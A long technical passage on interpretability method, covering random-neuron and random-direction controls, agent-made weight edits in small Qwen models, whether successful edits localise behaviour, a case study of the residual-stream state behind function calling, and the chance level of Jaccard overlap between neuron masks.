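Removing random neurons can substantially impair a model. When Koltcov and colleagues removed a random 5% of the neurons in every layer, correct solutions to second-order equations fell from 88% to 48%. The random set should come from the same layers as the mask, because some layers tolerate damage better than others. Even then, the comparison can favour the mask if the selected neurons have larger activations. For example, if their activations are around 5 and those of typical neurons are around 0.1, zeroing the selected neurons changes the residual stream far more, regardless of their function. The researcher can correct for this by choosing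 random neurons with similar activations.

Edits that add something to the stream have the same problem, and the control for them is a random direction of equal size. In the emotion task, the agent wrote a small classifier into the model's output weights, which raised accuracy on new comments from 8% to 41%. Replacing the classifier with random directions still doubled accuracy to 17%. Both versions made the model answer with a valid label nearly every time, and guessing among seven labels is right 14% of the time. The control therefore shows how much of the gain came from answering with valid labels alone. Macro-F1, a measure that gives each emotion equal weight, barely changed with the random directions (0.100 to 0.103) but rose to 0.415 with the classifier.

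The effect of a prompt instruction varies from task to task. Asking for honesty worked fairly well on one of the lying tests in the previous section. Asking the small Qwen model to use the reference notation didn't improve its BLEU score, which was 0.450 with the instruction and 0.461 without it. When a prompt works, the edit isn't needed to obtain the behaviour. The mask could still be correct, though, because an instruction also acts through the model's weights.

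### Units for mathematics and for other minds

In August 2025, Jamaa and colleagues used several of these controls when they searched for units behind mathematics and theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. They studied 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. In each model they zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, drawing 15 random sets. The models then took three multiple-choice tests on false beliefs and three on mathematics, two of them with images.

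Zeroing the top units did no more damage than zeroing the controls. On MATH, the mathematics test without images, zeroing the bottom units did significantly more damage than zeroing the top or random ones. Zeroing the units selected for mathematics also did more damage on all three false-belief tests than zeroing the theory-of-mind units.

These results refute the assumption that the units that respond strongly in such a contrast are the ones a task depends on. Without the controls, any loss of accuracy after zeroing the top units would have seemed to support that assumption.

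The ranking method makes the bottom units less puzzling. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active, but they ranked units by signed t-value, so the lowest-ranked units have negative values, meaning they respond more strongly to the control condition. For mathematics, the control was easy arithmetic, and a unit that is more active for 7 + 5 than for 143 + 178 may well be useful on a maths test. Units with t-values close to zero would be a better low-scoring control.

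Zeroing the mathematics units may have harmed theory of mind because those units help with many kinds of difficult task. Neuroscientists compare hard and easy arithmetic to find the brain's multiple-demand network, which they link to working memory, attention and control across such tasks. The mathematics contrast may have found something similar in language models. The units are evidently not specific to mathematics, but the contrast was poorly suited to finding units that are.

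The study provides little evidence about MLP neurons because its units were coordinates of each layer's output. Each coordinate sums the contributions of many components, so zeroing one also erases what earlier layers added to it. A few coordinates can also have extremely large values, and whichever group happened to include one could have done the most damage. The team also averaged activations over all tokens and did not try partner values. Kryvosheieva and colleagues got better results with closely matched sentences, which suggests that contrasts can work when the pairs are good.

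A stricter threshold would not be enough to show that the selected units produce the behaviour. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also uses a t-test and zeroing to study theory of mind, but selects only units whose difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This excludes units that pass by chance, but still admits units that reliably respond to the difference between the paired requests without influencing the answer.

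### The same repair in different places

A behaviour may not be stored in the edited weights even if the edit passes every control, which means it changes the behaviour, leaves other abilities intact and has a far larger effect than random edits. Koltcov and colleagues' experiment on notation shows why.

The agent, which ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had full access to the small Qwen model's weights and started afresh in each of three runs. Each time, it discovered that BLEU depended on notation. The reference answers always put braces around subscripts and exponents, and the model often left them out. The agent then edited a different part of the model in each run:

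| Edit | Weights changed | BLEU, second-order equations | BLEU, polynomial equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.461 | 0.363 |
| Run 1: 64 neurons' output columns, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| Run 2: two rows of the embedding matrix | 3,072 | 0.571 | 0.886 |
| Run 3: 85 neurons' output columns, last layer | 130,335 | 0.551 | 0.884 |
| Random columns, layers 15 and 19 | 98,304 | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 |
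| Run 1's columns, random direction | 98,304 | 0.457 | 0.359 |

The embedding matrix holds one vector per token, and this model also uses those vectors to score the next token, so changing a row directly raises or lowers that token's logit. In run 3, the agent instead trained a detector on the activations of 85 neurons to identify when a choice about braces was coming up, then made those neurons write the preferred notation into the residual stream.

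The gains carried over to new problems, where the edited models solved 76–83% of second-order equations correctly, compared with 81% for the unedited model. The edits changed how the model wrote its answers but did not make it better at solving equations. If the agent had stopped after run 1, the failure of the random edits would have looked like strong evidence that notation is stored in layers 15 and 19. The other two runs show that edits elsewhere in the model can produce the same change.

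The repetition in Qwen3.5-0.8B is a second example. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fixed it by editing layers 15 and 19. Later that month, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In both studies, the editing model could test its changes on practice problems but could not use gradients.

Claude edited only the output stage. It multiplied the scale of the final normalisation by 0.68, lowered the scores of four variants of the word "Wait", which the model kept repeating, and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) again used GPT-6 Astra as the editor, but did not allow changes to the output stage. Three separate searches all edited the MLP block of layer 23, the model's last layer, and the most successful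 one changed a single column. Syed's edit, which did use gradients, was mostly in the first three layers.

The following scores are for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The studies used similar but not identical settings:

| Edit | Location | Weights changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | MLP output, layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
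| Kundu | Output stage | 6,144 | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, best search | MLP output, layer 23 | 1,023 | 8.4% | 37.8% |

Under Takehi and colleagues' settings, Syed's edit of 1,398 weights reached 45.7%. A repair was still possible with the output stage excluded, but the three searches in layer 23 had very uneven results. Two of them gained 5.0 and 27.3 points, and each changed between one and two million weights.

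Kundu's edit stops the loops partly by making "Wait" less likely, but this does not show that the loops are stored in the vector for "Wait". Part of the gain does not depend on particular tokens, because shrinking the final normalisation multiplies every logit by 0.68. This has almost the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its next token. Kundu tested the shrinking alone and got 20.9%, or 28% of the total gain.

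Takehi and colleagues' edit is also easy to misread. Kundu describes it as subtracting a direction associated with looping. When Syed compared the published weights with the original ones, the change turned out to be

*W*′ = *W* − 6*uu*ᵀ*W*

where *u* is the direction, with length 1. Subtracting *uu*ᵀ*W* once would remove everything the edited columns write along *u*. Subtracting it six times turns a contribution of 1 into −5. The edit therefore doesn't show what happens without this contribution, because it replaces it with a stronger push the other way.

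Edits with similar scores can also produce different behaviour. With Takehi and colleagues' edit, the model reasons at length, using a median of 23,000 tokens per answer. It finishes 68% of its answers and gets 77% of those right. With Syed's 1,398 weights, half of the answers take fewer than 1,200 tokens, and the model finishes 88% but gets only 52% of those right. Adding a larger edit of Syed's at half strength to Takehi and colleagues' edit raised the score to 62.2%, compared with 46.7% and 52.1% for each alone. Combining the edits should have gained much less if both merely triggered the same change in the model.

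### Why a successful edit does not fix a location

The residual stream explains why so many places work. Let *w* be the vector for one token minus the vector for another, and let *cᵢ* be what component *i* adds to the stream. Ignoring the final rescaling, the gap between the two logits is

*m* = *w* · (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … )

Adding the vector Δ*w*/‖*w*‖² to any of the contributions raises *m* by Δ. The calculation is less exact in early layers, because later layers respond to the change. But in principle, editing any component that writes to the stream can raise *m*, whether or not that component had anything to do with the behaviour.

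Some components need a smaller weight change than others to produce the same shift. A neuron with activation *a* and output column *d* adds *a* × *d* to the stream, so changing the stream's dot product with *w* by Δ requires adding Δ*w*/(*a*‖*w*‖²) to the column. If Δ is 2 and *w* has length 1, a neuron with an activation of 4 needs a change of length 0.5, and one with an activation of 0.1 needs a change of length 20. A search for small edits will therefore favour neurons that are strongly active whenever the edit should apply. Run 3 in the notation experiment selected neurons that signalled an upcoming choice about braces. Such neurons are good places for an edit even if they had no effect on that choice in the original model.

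Syed found that 888 of the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients were in four columns of the first three layers. The channels that feed those columns barely vary: one has an average of −2.69 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Qwen3.5 has no bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds whatever its input, but a column fed by a nearly constant channel can act as one. To check this, Syed trained only these four columns, then replaced that edit with three fixed vectors added to the unedited model. The model solved 45.8% of 96 problems with the vectors, 42.7% with the edit and 11.5% with neither. The largest gradients were therefore mostly at a convenient place to add a constant, which need not be where the looping begins.

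Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the general point three years earlier in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, contributed to recalling each of 652 facts. They then edited the facts with ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing one layer's MLP output matrix, and compared the two results for each fact.

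Tracing did not predict which edits would succeed, as it should have if facts were easiest to change where tracing located them. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and success was slightly negative (−0.13). Even when the edits had goals closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing or strengthening facts, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

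Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. They still think causal tracing shows where the model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, but they distinguish this from where an edit would best change the answer. If they are right, a successful edit adds no evidence about where the model carried the fact.

However, selected components may often beat random ones, as they did in the notation experiment. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used linear probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, then added to each head's output the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers. This worked much better than the same edit at 16 random heads.

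Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edits at random heads were often as good as those at the selected heads, and both came close to an edit trained on all heads. They also trained a separate edit for each of 24 randomly chosen heads, and five of these matched the edit to all heads. None of those five heads had stood out in the probes. The selected heads' earlier advantage seems to have come from the simple way of building the edit, which used the same activations as the selection. These results cover one behaviour in one model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

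A random edit and an edit trained at a random location are therefore different controls. If a random edit fails, the content of the edit matters. Only training a new edit at random locations can show whether the location matters too. Syed did this at two sizes, and these are the scores on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, where the unedited model got 15.4%:

| Trained weights | Largest gradients | Random locations |
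|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

Location matters a great deal when editing 1,398 weights but hardly matters with 139,750, and Takehi and colleagues' edit was almost as large as the latter. The result for 1,398 weights goes against the strongest reading of Wang and Veitch's result, that any location will do. But most of the best locations stood out for their steady activation, which makes them easy to use but is weak evidence of what they normally do.

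*Tree-Ising* (2026) offers some support for layers 15 and 19. It scores every MLP block by how much the block writes along the direction associated with looping, and also selects those two layers. The agreement suggests that the unedited model does write along this direction there, but it doesn't show that the loops depend on it. Syed's four-column edit gives a reason to doubt that they do. The edit stopped most of the loops, but on looping text it barely changed the stream's alignment with the direction, which went from 0.214 to 0.206 in layer 15. Takehi and colleagues' edit lowered it to 0.065.

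A trained edit can write whatever vector changes the output, so it can succeed in places the model does not normally use. With request pairs, patching inserts only partner values, which are activations the model itself computed on a nearly identical prompt. If copying them into a small mask produces the behaviour, and copying them into other masks of the same size does not, the result is better evidence of how the model normally works than a successful trained edit.

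## A full case: the decision to call a function

In October 2026, Gong and colleagues used request pairs and patching to study how models decide whether to call a function. They tested seven models but did most of the work on Qwen3-8B. They located a state in the residual stream, and tracing that state to particular weights takes several more steps.

### The pairs

The 500 pairs use programming tasks from public collections and follow the pattern of the "save" and "explore" example in the first section. Target requests begin with an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and counterparts with an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The team switched off Qwen3's optional reasoning, which would otherwise come before the function call, and kept only pairs in which the model called a function for the target request and replied with text to the counterpart.

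The 300 discovery pairs and 200 held-out pairs use the same verbs but differ somewhat in content. "Inspect" appears in 6 discovery pairs and 40 held-out pairs, and tasks from the CodeContests collection make up 21% of the discovery pairs and 68% of the held-out pairs. These differences make the held-out test a little harder than a random split would.

### From a patching sweep to one vector

To locate the decision within the model, the team ran each held-out counterpart and replaced the residual stream at one token in one layer with the values from its target request. The rest of the model then ran as usual. They repeated this for every layer, at the verb and at the last token of the prompt. The effect moved from the verb to the last token over successive layers. At layer 24 (of 36, counting from 0), replacing the values at the last token made the model call a function on every counterpart.

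That patch copies everything the stream holds at the last token, including details of the particular task. To test whether one common difference is enough, the team averaged the differences over the discovery pairs:

*μ* = average of (*h* on the target request − *h* on the counterpart)

Here *h* is the stream at the last token as it enters layer 24. They then added *μ* to the held-out counterparts and subtracted it from the held-out target requests:

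| | Calls before | Calls after | Logit of the call marker before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparts, *μ* added | 0% | 100% | 25.11 | 32.50 |
| Target requests, *μ* subtracted | 100% | 0% | 32.28 | 24.80 |

Two scores compare these changes with the original gap between the two kinds of request, which is 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17:

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 1.04

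A score of 1 means that the vector closes the whole gap, so both interventions slightly overshoot. Scores near 1 are not very surprising, because adding *μ* moves the average counterpart to the average target request by construction, at least on the discovery pairs, and the logit should shift by about the whole gap if later layers respond roughly in proportion. The held-out results are more informative, because the same vector switched every prompt, whatever the task. "Necessity" also has a narrow meaning here, since subtracting *μ* puts the model into the state that normally goes with analysis verbs but doesn't rule out other routes to a call.

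The team chose layer 24 using the same held-out pairs on which they tested the vector. A separate experiment makes this less of a worry. They computed a new vector for each of four layers from 200 pairs and tested it on 300 others:

| Prompts that led to a call | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparts, vector added | 82.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Target requests, vector subtracted | 45.7% | 12.0% | 0% | 0% |
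| Counterparts, random vector added | 0% | 0.3% | 18.7% | 0% |

Layer 24 is the first of the four where both interventions work completely, and the only one where a random vector of the same length produced many calls. A single random vector can have an unusual effect by chance, so a better control would average over many of them.

From layer 1 onwards, a linear probe at the last token can distinguish the two kinds of request. But the difference along *μ* stays near zero for the first fifteen layers and grows sharply only in layers 20 to 23.

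### Transfer to other requests

The team then applied the vector from the coding pairs to quite different requests. The table gives the share of calls that subtraction stopped, or of text answers that addition turned into calls:

| Setting | Intervention | *μ* | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, SQL and email | Add | 100% | 0% |
| Web search, SQL and email | Subtract | 100% | 0% |
| Agent conversations | Add | 70.0% | 0% |
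| Agent conversations | Subtract | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| Requests without an action verb | Subtract | 93.1% | Not reported |
| The same, at 1.5 times the strength | Subtract | 100% | 16.2% |

The web search, database (SQL) and email requests, with 100 pairs for each, are the easiest test. They use the same layout as the coding prompts, and the team kept the vector's direction unchanged but adjusted its length for each domain using separate pairs from that domain.

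The agent conversations come from τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for a telecoms company. Each contains 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and offers 16 to 43 functions. The team used the original vector unchanged. Gong and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 199 calls to stop, sampling error alone gives the 36.7% figure a range of about 30% to 43%. Adding the vector raised the call marker's logit by an average of 19.42, compared with 7.39 on the coding prompts. Later layers evidently respond quite differently to the same vector in a long conversation.

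Results on τ²-Bench varied widely across the seven models, each tested with its own vector. Subtracting the vector stopped 97% of calls in Qwen3-14B but only 36.7% in Qwen3-8B, the lowest rate of the seven. Adding it turned 92% of text answers into calls in Mistral-Small-3.2 but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, even though Qwen3.5-4B's request pairs also came from telecoms conversations in τ²-Bench.

The requests without an action verb include questions and remarks such as "I haven't gotten to … yet". The team wrote 600 of these and tested subtracting the vector on 160 that led to a call. They didn't test adding it, so this experiment shows only that subtracting the vector can stop such calls. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at 1.5 times the strength stopped 73.8% of the calls, which suggests that calls on indirect requests can be easy to disrupt.

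Evidence for a general tendency to call functions also comes from work without request pairs. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to make a call, then subtracted the average activations for the lowest-ranked questions from those for the highest-ranked. In Qwen3-4B, the resulting direction worked best in layers 21 to 24, and it also controlled calls to six functions that were absent when it was computed.

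The same team found less in common between functions in an earlier paper, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026). They computed separate vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question. Each vector controlled its own behaviour, but the three relied on largely different features. Both results would make sense if the decision to call a function had a shared part and a part specific to each function. Neither part has to determine which function the model picks, which is the choice Wu and colleagues steered.

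### A readiness to call, and what suppresses it

Most of the model's tendency to call a function comes from the instructions for formatting a call. With those instructions as the only system text, and no function available, the average probability of a call was above 0.99 for both neutral and analysis verbs. The function's description makes the model sensitive to the request. When the team replaced the description with irrelevant text of the same length, the probability fell to 0.73 for neutral verbs and rose to 0.16 for analysis verbs. The gap between these probabilities shrank almost as much as when the team deleted the description, so the description's content matters more than its length.

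The model's readiness to call a function also depends on having a task. It made no calls in response to greetings or unrelated questions, but made a call 32.3% of the time when given a programming task without any request.

Gong and colleagues conclude that analysis verbs suppress this readiness, while execution verbs mostly leave it unchanged. The call rates seem to support this, since analysis verbs lower the rate by 87 percentage points compared with neutral verbs, and execution verbs raise it by only 13. However, a rate cannot exceed 100%, so it understates the effect of execution verbs. Log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have no upper limit. The average probabilities in that experiment were 0.0080, 0.8547 and 0.9993 for analysis, neutral and execution verbs, which correspond to log-odds of about −4.8, 1.8 and 7.3. On this scale, analysis verbs lower the tendency by 6.6 and execution verbs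 raise it by 5.5. Log-odds of average probabilities are only a rough guide, but they suggest that execution verbs also have a substantial effect.

The team's second line of evidence comes from transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP block's output as a sum of features from a large dictionary. For each feature in layers 20 to 23, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two kinds of request by how far it writes along *μ*. Ignoring signs, features more active on the counterparts contributed 9.5 in total, and features more active on the target requests contributed 4.8. Features for execution verbs dominated in layer 20, but those for analysis verbs led slightly in layers 21 and 22 and by more than four to one in layer 23. The analysis side led overall in all seven models, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.3.

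An intervention supports the idea of suppression more directly. Of the 655,360 features in the four layers, the team switched off the five that pushed hardest against *μ* on the counterparts. The call rate on the counterparts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%, compared with 2.5% when the team instead switched off random suppressing features from the same layers.

But the transcoders seem to miss much of what the MLP blocks do. The layer 23 block contributes 22.5 units of the difference along *μ*, while all its transcoder features together contribute at most 7.4. If both figures use the same scale, as their definitions imply, the features explain no more than a third of that block's contribution. So although the evidence that suppression happens is good, the two-to-one ratio may not hold for the part the transcoders miss.

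### Why the verb is not the behaviour

In the crossover test described earlier, "review" led to a call 4% of the time with the file-writing function and 100% of the time with the review function. The division into execution and analysis verbs therefore holds only for the file-writing function.

A neuron or feature that is more active on "review" than on "write" may therefore be responding to the word, to the lack of a suitable function, or to the decision not to call. Gong and colleagues interpret the main group of suppressing features as signalling that no action is needed. One of them, in layer 23, promotes words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". But they based these labels partly on which request verbs activated each feature, and they report only call rates for the crossover test. Measuring the same features in that test would help to distinguish these explanations, because features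 that respond to the lack of a suitable function should be inactive when "review" comes with a review function.

### The components before and after layer 24

In layers 20 to 23, MLP blocks supply 77.7% of what the model writes along *μ*, and attention heads supply the rest. To test the blocks' role, the team exchanged the outputs of all four between the two prompts of a pair, at the last token only. Each swap moved the state about three quarters of the way towards the other prompt's along *μ*, but the effects on behaviour were very unequal:

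| Calls | Target requests | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 3.0% |
| MLP outputs swapped | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Swapped, then original position along *μ* restored | 100% | 0% |
| Swapped, then everything except that position restored | 58.0% | 99.5% |

The model evidently calls the function over most of the range and stops only when the state is close to that of an analysis request. This fits the idea that the model is ready to call unless strongly suppressed. The third row is good evidence that the blocks act through *μ*, since restoring one coordinate of the stream undid the effect of swapping four whole blocks.

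That coordinate may not control the decision as completely elsewhere. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates*, setting every question to the same position along the tool-use direction raised Qwen3-4B's call rate to only 16%, while adding the direction raised it to 82%. Adding it preserves the differences between questions, which the model may also need.

Components after layer 24 turn the state into the call marker. On target requests, three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the formatting instructions and add more to the marker's logit than they do on the counterparts. Adding *μ* to the counterparts brings these heads' contributions almost to the level of the target requests. But when the team copied the output of one head at a time from the target request into the counterpart, these three switched only 17.8%, 4.9% and 0% of the answers into calls. A head in layer 25 switched 36.9%,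 despite having almost no direct effect on the marker's logit, because its output affects later components. Copying the output of the MLP block in layer 34 gave a call rate of 41.0%, and copying just one of its transcoder features gave 37.0%.

Searches for a small circuit were less successful. One search selected 18 components, and copying their outputs from the target request into the counterpart recovered the full difference in score. But 18 components chosen at random recovered 98% of it, so the result is weak evidence that the selected components form such a circuit.

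A stricter test kept only the highest-ranked connections between components and held all others at the counterpart's values. With 2,000 connections, the network included all 18 selected components but recovered none of the difference. Recovering 81% required 100,000 connections among 1,075 components, about nine tenths of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks.

The study therefore locates a state in the residual stream, not a small set of weights. There is strong evidence that the decision on the coding prompts passes through this state, but reproducing that decision faithfully still requires most of the model's components.

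### A proposal for going on to neurons and weights

The steps below are a proposed way to score individual neurons or weights using the pairs from Gong and colleagues. They did not do this scoring themselves.

**Score the neurons by what they write along *μ*.** For each neuron in layers 20 to 23, take the activations at the last token and compute

score = (average *a* on target requests − average *a* on counterparts) × (*d* · *μ̂*)

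where *d* is the neuron's output vector and *μ̂* is *μ* scaled to length 1. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 1 on target requests and 4 on counterparts, and *d* · *μ̂* is −0.5. Its score is (1 − 4) × (−0.5) = 1.5. The score is positive because the neuron pushes against a call more strongly on the counterparts, which widens the gap. The mean difference that Herring and colleagues use would also pick up neurons that respond to the verb but write in unrelated directions.

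This is the formula the team applied to transcoder features, with neurons in place of the features. The four layers contain 49,152 neurons, far fewer than the 655,360 features. The calculation involves no approximation. The scores in a block add up exactly to the block's contribution, so a researcher can calculate what share of layer 23's 22.5 units a mask covers.

Neurons may also be the more stable choice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that many frequently active features in late layers closely match single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs.

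*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to choose neurons by how well they detect the decision. It found that one or two neurons could predict when a model would fail to make a necessary call. But at the paper's main setting, random sets of neurons detected errors almost as well as selected ones, and pushing on the detector's most important neurons had no more effect than the controls.

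They had more success with the neurons that wrote the most to the residual stream, about 13,000 in Qwen3-4B. They used these neurons' outputs to build a direction for each layer. Adding these directions to the stream cut the rate of calls made when no function was available from 53.4% to 11.4%. With directions built from random neurons in the same layers, the rate was 58.0%. This supports scoring neurons by what they write, although the team changed the stream rather than the neurons themselves.

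One way to test the mask is to copy the selected neurons' activations from the target requests into the held-out counterparts and count the calls. Swapping all four MLP blocks produced calls in 95% of cases, which is a natural benchmark for the mask. The reverse test is much less informative here, because even the full swap stopped only 7% of calls on the target requests. Recording the position along *μ* would also help, since a mask can move the state substantially before any answer changes. The controls should be several matched random sets.

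Repeating the measurements on the crossover prompts helps show what a suppressing neuron responds to. If the neuron stays active when "review" comes with a review function and the model makes a call, it probably responds to the word.

**Divide each neuron's score among its output weights.** If *dᵢ* is the *i*th weight in the output vector and *μ̂ᵢ* the *i*th coordinate of *μ̂*, the weight's share is

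(average *a* on target requests − average *a* on counterparts) × *dᵢ* × *μ̂ᵢ*

These shares add up to the neuron's score. The graded contrast from *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* would be a useful comparison, but a researcher would have to run it a second time with the two kinds of request swapped to find suppressing neurons.

**Edit the selected weights.** Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, provide a model for this step. They wanted to make reasoning models less sensitive to irrelevant information in maths problems, and computed their directions from 20 pairs of problems with and without such information. They scored neurons and attention heads by how much each wrote along a direction, then removed that direction from the output weights of the selected ones. For a neuron, the edit is

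*d′* = *d* − (*d* · *μ̂*) *μ̂*

The edit leaves the rest of the neuron's output unchanged. Accuracy on problems with irrelevant information rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points across five models. The same edit to the suppressing neurons in Qwen3-8B should make the model respond to analysis requests with calls. The agent conversations would then show whether the edit also causes unwanted calls elsewhere.

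The mask may be large. Fu and colleagues edited a quarter of all neurons with positive scores and every attention head with a positive score. If a few hundred neurons in Qwen3-8B came close to the 95% benchmark and random sets did not, their weights would be good candidates for the source of the suppression. If coming close took tens of thousands of neurons, the direction *μ* would remain the more useful description of the decision.

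## How far the result depends on the pairs chosen

A mask built from Gong and colleagues' 300 discovery pairs would be one of many that a researcher could have obtained for the same behaviour. Other pairs would give somewhat different scores, and so would other verbs, another kind of counterpart or another scoring rule. To find out how much each of these matters, the researcher changes one at a time and rebuilds the mask:

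| What changes | Check |
|---|---|
| The pairs drawn | Build one mask from each half of the discovery pairs |
| The wording | Build one mask per verb, template or format, and test each on the others' requests |
| The counterpart | Keep the same kind of target request and build one mask per kind of counterpart |
| The score or cut-off | Score the same recorded activations again |

Each check tests whether the masks contain the same neurons and whether editing those neurons has the same effect on held-out requests. The first check, which compares masks from two halves of one set, also provides the baseline for the others. If those masks share only 40% of their neurons, a 40% overlap between masks from two wordings is not evidence that wording matters.

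### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

The Jaccard overlap of two masks is the number of neurons they share divided by the number found in either mask. Two masks of 250 neurons each that share 100 have a Jaccard overlap of 100/400 = 0.25. Some studies instead report the share of one mask that is also in the other, which here is 40%. For masks of equal size, a share *s* corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of *s*/(2 − *s*).

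Unrelated masks also overlap a little by chance. Suppose that each contains *k* neurons drawn at random from *N*. Each neuron in the first mask has a *k*/*N* chance of being in the second, so the masks share *k*²/*N* neurons on average, and together they contain 2*k* − *k*²/*N*. Dividing one by the other gives

chance overlap ≈ (*k*²/*N*) / (2*k* − *k*²/*N*) = *k* / (2*N* − *k*)

For a mask of the top 0.1%, the overlap expected by chance is 0.001/1.999, or about 0.0005. In the small Qwen model, such a mask has about 250 neurons, and two random masks share 0.25 neurons on average. One shared neuron gives an overlap of 0.002, four times the chance level, and about 22% of random pairs of masks share at least one. The number of shared neurons is therefore worth reporting along with the ratio to chance.

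The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be in a mask, which is wrong if masks concentrate in a few layers. In that case the expected number of shared neurons has to be worked out layer by layer:

expected shared neurons = Σ (*k* in layer *l* of mask 1 × *k* in layer *l* of mask 2) / (neurons in layer *l*)

Suppose both masks have 200 of their 250 neurons in the last three layers, spread evenly over the 26,880 neurons there. Herring and colleagues found a similar concentration in a Llama model. The masks then share about 200²/26,880 = 1.5 neurons by chance, which gives an overlap of 0.003, six times the 0.0005 given by the simple formula. If all 250 neurons were in the last layer, the masks would share about 7, and the chance overlap would be 0.014. Anyone who compared the measured overlap with 0.0005 would therefore mistake the masks' concentration in the same layers for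 a tendency to select the same neurons.

Even the chance level calculated layer by layer can be too low, because some scores are higher for neurons with large activations, whatever the requests. Kryvosheieva and colleagues shuffled the labels within each set of pairs, which gives a chance level that also accounts for this.

### Drawing different pairs

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined a claim that a few neurons can be used to predict when a model is about to give a false answer. They put each question to Gemma 3 4B ten times and kept only the questions it answered correctly either every time or never. A sparse classifier then selected 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 neurons to tell the two groups apart.

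To test stability, they refitted the classifier on five bootstrap samples. Each was the same size as the original set but drawn from it with replacement, so some questions appeared several times and others not at all. The average overlap between the resulting masks was 0.47 for general trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for questions from web searches. These overlaps are far above chance, but a typical mask still lost a substantial part of its neurons when the sample changed.

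The type of classifier helps explain this, because its training adds a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which pushes most weights to zero. If two neurons are nearly identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1, the penalty is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half, so small chance differences in the data determine which one stays. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 1 for a single neuron but 0.5 for an even split, so training with it would keep both.

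Near copies seem to be common. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out. Randomly chosen neurons may often be this correlated with another neuron too, so a comparison with them would make the figure more informative. When Cavus and colleagues switched to an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, only 0–25% of the original selection remained.

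In *RACE* (August 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues reported higher overlaps for a different kind of score. They ranked neurons by how consistently each contributes to its own block's output while Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and took the top 1% in every layer as a mask. For MLP neurons, the mask built from 10 problems had an overlap of 0.58 with the mask from all 378. The overlap rose to 0.71 with 50 problems, 0.82 with 100 and 0.89 with 200.

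These figures are somewhat flattering because the smaller sets are part of the full one. If a score is an average over problems and *σ*² is its variance for a single problem, the difference between the average over 100 problems and the average over the 378 that include them has variance

*σ*² × (1/100 − 1/378) ≈ 0.0074 *σ*²

Two separate sets of 100 would give *σ*² × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.02 *σ*². The published comparison has only about 37% of that noise, so separate sets would probably give an overlap below 0.82.

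A third study found that changing the source of the texts altered the result much more than drawing a new sample from the same source. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for the units that best separate human from AI-written text in BERT, an older model that reads text but doesn't write it. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. With texts from one AI model, the masks (sets of selected units) from different training sets overlapped by 0.67 to 0.76 on average, although any two of those training sets shared most of their texts. When masks for six different AI models were compared with each other, the overlaps ranged from 0.00 to 0.24, with an average of 0.073.

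The overlap expected by chance is about 0.003 for masks of this size. The units selected for the four instruction-tuned models were concentrated in BERT's last layer, which held 30–36% of them. Calculating chance layer by layer accounts for this concentration and gives about 0.005 for two masks of 50 units with 17 in that layer. That is still too small to explain an overlap of 0.24. Pairs of a base model and an instruction-tuned model overlapped by at most 0.05, and three of these pairs did not overlap at all. The base models have few of their units in the last layer, so the layer-by-layer calculation hardly changes the chance level for these pairs.

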